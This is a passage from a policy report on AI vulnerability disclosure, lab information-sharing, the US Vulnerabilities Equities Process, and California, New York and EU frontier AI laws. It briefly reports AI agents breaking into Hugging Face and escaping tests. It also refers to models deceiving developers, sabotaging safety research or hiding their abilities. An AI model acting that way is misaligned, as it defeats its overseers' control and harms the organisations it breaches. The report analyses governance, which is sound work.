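| Maker of the affected software | Write and distribute a patch | It may delay the patch, or a partner may leak the details |
| Other labs | Check their own models, tests and customers for the same problem | They may use the details to compete, or stay silent because they all share the problem |
| National cyber agency | Warn hospitals, banks and power companies together | It may keep a flaw for spying |
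| Independent evaluator | Check the lab's claims | It depends on the lab for access and may have to accept redactions |
| Vetted researcher | Repeat the work and look for related flaws | Someone may steal the account, or the lab may forbid publication |

Leaks like those before the PHP2Shell patch are an old problem. Microsoft has a program that tells security companies about flaws shortly before it releases patches, so that their products can block attacks as soon as the patches come out. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese firewall maker, Hangzhou DPTech, from the program for leaking details of a serious Windows flaw.

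Evaluators are more likely to run short of resources than to leak what they receive. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations. But Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said it did not have the staff and computing power that the companies have. If a centre receives every new model but can test only some of them thoroughly, the public may think the models have had more scrutiny than they have.

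### What the labs tell each other

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the three categories of information it covers. A "vulnerability" is a weakness in a frontier model, such as a jailbreak, so a flaw in other software, such as curl, wouldn't count. A "threat" is an attempt to break into a model or manipulate it. "Capabilities of concern" include hacking and acting without supervision. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to test their own safeguards.

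According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and made their models safer as a result. The Forum gives no totals or worked examples, so outsiders can't tell how much the agreement achieves. For instance, they don't know whether OpenAI warned the other members when one of its agents reached the internet in May 2026. A warning could have prompted Anthropic to search its own logs sooner.

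The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier labs, but the law may discourage this. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what competitors can tell each other under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public can obtain information that a company has volunteered to the government.

The Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing something obliges them to report it to a regulator. Its members would have to do the reporting, so they have an interest in keeping that duty narrow. The warning is still sensible, and lawmakers can address it by making the incident itself trigger the duty. A lab would then have to report a break-in whether or not it had told its rivals.

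### When a government keeps a flaw

An intelligence agency that learns of a flaw can tell the maker or use the flaw for spying. The United States decides which to do through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a charter that the White House published in November 2017. An agency that obtains a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which notifies the other agencies within one business day. Those agencies have five business days to say whether they have a stake in the flaw.

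A review board then weighs how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw would be for intelligence or policing. The board includes the intelligence agencies and departments such as Commerce and Homeland Security. Its members try to reach agreement and vote if they can't. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the government aims to tell the product's maker within seven business days. If they decide to keep it secret, the board reconsiders the decision every year. Agreements with foreign partners can also restrict disclosure.

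Software makers, foreign hospitals and the public have no seat on the board, though they bear much of the risk if a secret gets out. Before the charter existed, the NSA used a Windows flaw for more than five years, former officials told the *Washington Post*. It told Microsoft about the flaw only after losing control of its exploit, EternalBlue. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and in May the WannaCry ransomware used the exploit to spread around the world, disrupting English hospitals.

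The government publishes few figures about the process. It disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, according to an unclassified report, and ten of those had first come before the board in an earlier year. The report didn't include how many flaws the government had kept secret. Anthropic alone has reported more than 5,000 flaws to open-source projects. If agencies start searching with similar models, a board that debates each flaw will struggle to keep up, and some flaws may stay secret only because the board hasn't reached them.

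With ordinary software, a lab can mostly avoid this problem by telling the maker about a flaw no later than it tells the government, because the flaw is much less useful to a spy agency once a patch is on its way. With cryptographic weaknesses, there is no single maker to tell, so OpenAI and Anthropic had to rely more heavily on governments in December 2026.

### Why one government isn't enough

In July 2026 the White House set up a group through which AI developers and essential services share flaws that AI has found. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that the president had told four bodies, including the NSA, to create it. The group could save American banks and hospitals much duplicated work, but it does not include hospitals in countries such as Kenya. It also means that the NSA, which runs the secretariat for deciding which flaws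 the government keeps secret, could help design the channel for fixing them.

The government has also kept its own testing methods secret. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* says that the framework asks labs to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Semafor's columnist defends the secrecy partly because learning about the models early could help the United States hack others as well as defend itself. That is a reasonable aim for a government, but defenders in other countries can hardly rely on US officials to put their safety first.

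Secrecy also makes it hard for Americans to judge the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept what AI produces purely on "institutional faith". The government could publish which abilities it tests for, and how many models it has tested, without publishing the test questions.

Telling every government would be worse. Since 2021 China has required software makers to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, which may let its spies see them early. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency with its own process for keeping flaws secret. A better compromise is to tell a few governments with different interests, including at least one agency that doesn't spy, such as Germany's BSI. The lab should set a date for telling everyone else, because each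 agency might otherwise wait for the others to agree.

### Proposals for an early-warning system

Two papers from 2024 proposed a more orderly arrangement. One of them, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* by O'Brien and colleagues, suggested a US clearing house for reports about dangerous abilities, based partly on how researchers report software flaws. For example, an evaluator who found that an unreleased model could break into hospital networks would tell the clearing house. Its staff would assess the report and pass it to the agencies and companies best placed to respond, ideally before many people had access to such a model. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary.

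*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt and colleagues, focused on what labs should report and to whom. Officials, rival developers and outside experts need different details. A lab could therefore give officials a full account of a dangerous test result, and give rivals a version that omits trade secrets but still lets them look for the same ability in their own models.

When the papers appeared, an order from President Biden already required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since then, the government and the labs have separately built parts of both proposals. The Forum connects six companies, CAISI tests models, and the coordination group handles flaws in software. But most of these arrangements are voluntary, and no public body is clearly responsible for passing warnings about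 new abilities to everyone who needs to prepare.

A month after a government order took Mythos 5 offline, Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposed an "AI threat fusion center" to fill a gap of this kind. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, address flaws in the models themselves. They point out that researchers often tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several, and they want a centre that would send a standard report to every affected developer. The Forum's jailbreak collections do some of this, but only for its members.

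### What the law requires

Three laws cover what a frontier lab must tell the public or officials. California's *SB 53* took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice.

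| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Similar documents | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
| Officials only | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Incident reports | Full framework, full model reports and incident reports |
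| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| What a lab may leave out in public | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Similar details | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |
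| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's strictest requirements apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue (Fortune, 2026). These developers must explain how they assess and limit "catastrophic" risks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

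That definition leaves out most of the incidents that labs disclosed in 2026. State officials cited by Mission Local said the law didn't apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. SB 53 therefore didn't require OpenAI to publish its account of the attack.

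The EU code looks better suited to such a case because its definition of serious breaches includes cyber attacks, though it is less clear how the code applies to a model that isn't yet on the European market. Labs are also asked to submit a short first report, then updates, and a final report once they have resolved the incident. This answers the Forum's objection that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports. OpenAI and Hugging Face both misjudged the agents' motive at first, but officials could have acted on the list of affected systems long before anyone understood the motive.

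The federal government may still override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could also replace them with a national rule, and two House members, one from each party, had drafted an AI bill by June 2026 (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). SB 53 has survived so far. In September OpenAI still said that it complied with the law and did not claim that the law was invalid.

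### Did GPT-5.3-Codex break the law?

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cyber risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by not applying the extra safeguards that its own safety framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to prevent the model itself from misbehaving, for example by sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

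OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy. The company admitted that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote, in a post that Nolan quotes, that they didn't look ambiguous to him.

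OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives the critics some support. It says the model's cyber range results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". That improvement doesn't prove the model had crossed OpenAI's threshold, and the model failed every challenge in one outside test of multi-stage attacks. But OpenAI applied a stricter standard to hacking than to autonomy. It treated the model as High for hacking because it couldn't rule that level out. For autonomy, it accepted indirect tests that found no problem, while admitting that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, it would probably have added the safeguards.

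That makes OpenAI's decision questionable, but not necessarily illegal. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no finding or penalty has become public. The case showed how easily a lab can defend itself when it both writes and interprets the rule.

A second dispute followed over OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, which applies parts of the company's older framework to legal requirements in California and the EU. In it, OpenAI promises to place each new model in a risk tier for cyber attacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

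OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had rated Astra "Critical" for cyber risk under the older framework, so the public received a clear warning about hacking. The omission matters more for loss of control, which the older framework doesn't assess in the same way. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but that would be a weak defence, because SB 53 requires a lab to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under its framework.

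California sued OpenAI in November under other laws. The complaint alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

### Does a legal minimum protect the more open lab?

The best argument for requiring all labs to publish a common minimum is that no lab would then lose business for being honest. Suppose two labs each have ten incidents a year in which agents escape from a test. If only one lab publishes them, customers compare ten incidents with none and may choose the lab that stayed silent. If the law makes both publish, customers see ten incidents at each.

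SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a framework and model reports, so a lab no longer stands out merely for having them. But the law doesn't cover most break-ins by agents, so a lab that discloses them can still look worse than a rival that never searched its logs. Smaller developers are also exempt from the heaviest duties, even if their models are nearly as capable.

The law can even leave a lab worse off for making precise commitments. If one lab promises to publish its cyber test results within 14 days of a release, and another promises to publish them "as appropriate", and both take a month, only the first has broken its promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The frameworks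 often used phrases such as "may consider", and some commitments had become weaker over time. These scores predate SB 53's enforcement, so the law didn't cause the vague wording, but it now gives companies' lawyers a reason to keep that wording.

Lawmakers could fix this by specifying the minimum contents themselves. In August OpenAI asked California to move in that direction, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI made the request after its own failure had become public, and its rivals would share the cost of the new rule. The proposal is still good, especially if the law also makes labs report what they find.

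### Can a lab redact the important parts?

A lab has good reason to withhold details that attackers could use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a public summary of an internal report on its safeguards, leaves out such details. But a lab could give the same reason for withholding almost any embarrassing result about cyber risk.

Under SB 53, a lab that redacts something must say, where security allows, what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years. It doesn't have to send that version to the state, so an unjustified redaction may go unnoticed unless somebody asks. An employee might object, and ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that labs must give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns about catastrophic risk.

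In the EU, officials receive the full documents and can see what a lab left out, but the public may get only a summary, and only when one is necessary under the code. California could keep its wider duty to publish and add a requirement that officials check a sample of the full reports. They would need enough technical staff to recognise when a lab's reason for withholding something is poor.

Officials can also have trouble obtaining unredacted documents. California says in its lawsuit that OpenAI answered its subpoenas partly with "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", according to The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop. OpenAI says it has shared information constructively. A legal right to inspect full reports would be much more useful with a short deadline and a judge who could quickly settle disputes about what a lab may withhold.
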